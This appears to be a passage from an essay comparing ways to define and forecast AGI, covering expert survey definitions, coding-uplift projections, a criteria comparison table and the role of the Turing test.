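Surveys of researchers often ask about jobs instead. The group AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) defines as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring "every" task makes this definition very strict. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, its author imagines that people might reserve 1 per cent of remote jobs for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. That would hardly matter to anyone worried about the effects of AI, but it could keep a literal criterion from being met for decades. The author concludes that the most measurable and uncontroversial definition isn't necessarily the best one to forecast.

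The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more forgiving definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025, on 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as human labour.

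The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the "if". An 80 per cent chance that it happens at all, times a 50 per cent chance of 2050 or earlier, is only 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent, which is around 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

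Mixing up definitions surely explains some of the large differences between published AGI dates, but there is also a good deal of uncertainty about the technology. Even under a single definition, the panel's forecasts span 26 years between the 25 and 75 per cent points. *Futures of Intelligence* therefore puts too much weight on definitions when it claims that the differences come almost entirely from mixing them up.

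Letting a panel settle the question makes somebody responsible for an answer, but the forecast then concerns what experts will say, and they may say it years after the system exists. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, raised a related objection to an earlier question, which asked what share of panelists would choose each of several scenarios. The published results presented those shares as probabilities. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority.

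Some evidence suggests that the majority's forecast is too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, experts in the panel's own survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed three weeks later.

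AI Forecast Ledger offers only indirect evidence about how slowly a panel would agree, so it doesn't clearly contradict Todd. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 came true, but it collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be the boldest. The misses are also forecasting errors, and recognising a system that already exists should be easier than predicting one.

AI companies have set themselves similar but less precise standards. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning a system that is more skilled than the most capable people, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it is unclear whether the term covers a fairly broad range of capability, which would make the prediction easier to satisfy.

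### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, forecasts 2028, according to Lee's comparison. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) ties this stage to uplift, a measurable quantity that is roughly the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The forecasters expect an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of about 20. Their full model gives 32 in the median case, but they think the true figure is a little lower.

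Their simplest method assumes that uplift keeps doubling at a constant rate. If uplift is now *u* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 20 after

*d* × log₂(20 / *u*) months.

If uplift were 2 today and doubled every six months, for example, it would reach the threshold in 20 months. Raising the threshold to 32 would extend that to 24 months. With the original threshold, a doubling time of a year would extend it to 40. The forecast therefore depends much more on how fast uplift grows than on the exact threshold.

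This method can give a warning before the threshold is reached, because anyone with the data can see uplift rise from 5 to 10. But AI companies hold the best data, and they have their own reasons to report high or low numbers. A machine that writes all the code might also be poor at choosing which experiments to run, in which case research would speed up much less than coding.

### How they compare

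The ratings below are judgments, and the Turing test in the first row is Barnett's long version.

| Criterion | Clear wording | Someone able to settle it | Resistance to training for the test | Closeness to economic or dangerous effects | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long adversarial Turing test | Fair | Metaculus, but nobody has to run it | Fair, with expert judges | Close to fraud, far from most others | Uncertain |
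| Marcus–Brundage list | Mixed | Yes, an agreed panel | Fair | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Benchmark scores | Good, if the test conditions are fixed | Yes | Poor | Weak | Long, but hard to interpret |
| Turning $100,000 into $1 million | Good on the sum, poor on attempts | Anyone with the accounts | Good | Strong, but in one trade | Short |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Good | Yes, but slowly | Good | Very strong | Little or none |
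| Automated coder | Fair | Mainly AI companies | Fair | Strong | Probably the best |

There is a trade-off between the last two columns, because a criterion that measures an effect directly can't give much warning of it. The extreme case is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which came up in the comments on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. Its criterion is the end of the world, which is the danger itself, so it can't give any warning. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky couldn't use the money if the world ended. Yudkowsky pays him back with winnings if it has not ended by 1 January 2030.

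Benchmarks can settle a forecast quickly and cheaply, but developers can train on similar questions until a high score is little evidence of general intelligence. Such training is less of a problem for the money test or the job definition, because a company that trained a model until it could reliably run businesses or do accounting would have built what the criterion is meant to detect.

The best choice therefore depends on the purpose. A benchmark with agreed test conditions suits two friends who want a result without an argument. Coding uplift is more useful to a government that wants time to act, if outsiders can audit the figures. The institute's definition suits an economist who cares about wages and can wait for a result.

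### Keeping the Turing test as one sign among several

Computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI, and he proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" instead. He and Suleyman are right that the traditional test isn't enough on its own, but their case against using it alongside other measures is weaker.

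The Turing test measures whether a model can pass as human, which the other rows of the table do not. A model could satisfy all of them even if everyone knew it was a machine, so those results wouldn't show whether it could pass as a stranger's friend for a week. The test also doesn't require any company's internal data, and it may stay useful longer than a benchmark with fixed questions.

Tests also provide stronger combined evidence when they are wrong for different reasons. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 10 per cent chance of being transformative, and a transformative model is three times as likely as a lesser one to pass a hard Turing test. A pass raises the forecaster's estimate to 25 per cent. If the model then completes a month of paid work, and that evidence is equally strong and independent, the estimate rises to 50 per cent. The second increase would be much smaller if the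 developers had trained the model specifically for both tasks.

The results should stay separate, however. If a system must meet every condition on a list, adding a Turing test can only delay the announcement of AGI. Announcing AGI when a system meets any one condition risks doing so too early, because six independent signs that each give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time would produce at least one false alarm 47 per cent of the time. Anyone who follows several signs should decide beforehand how much each result would change the forecast.
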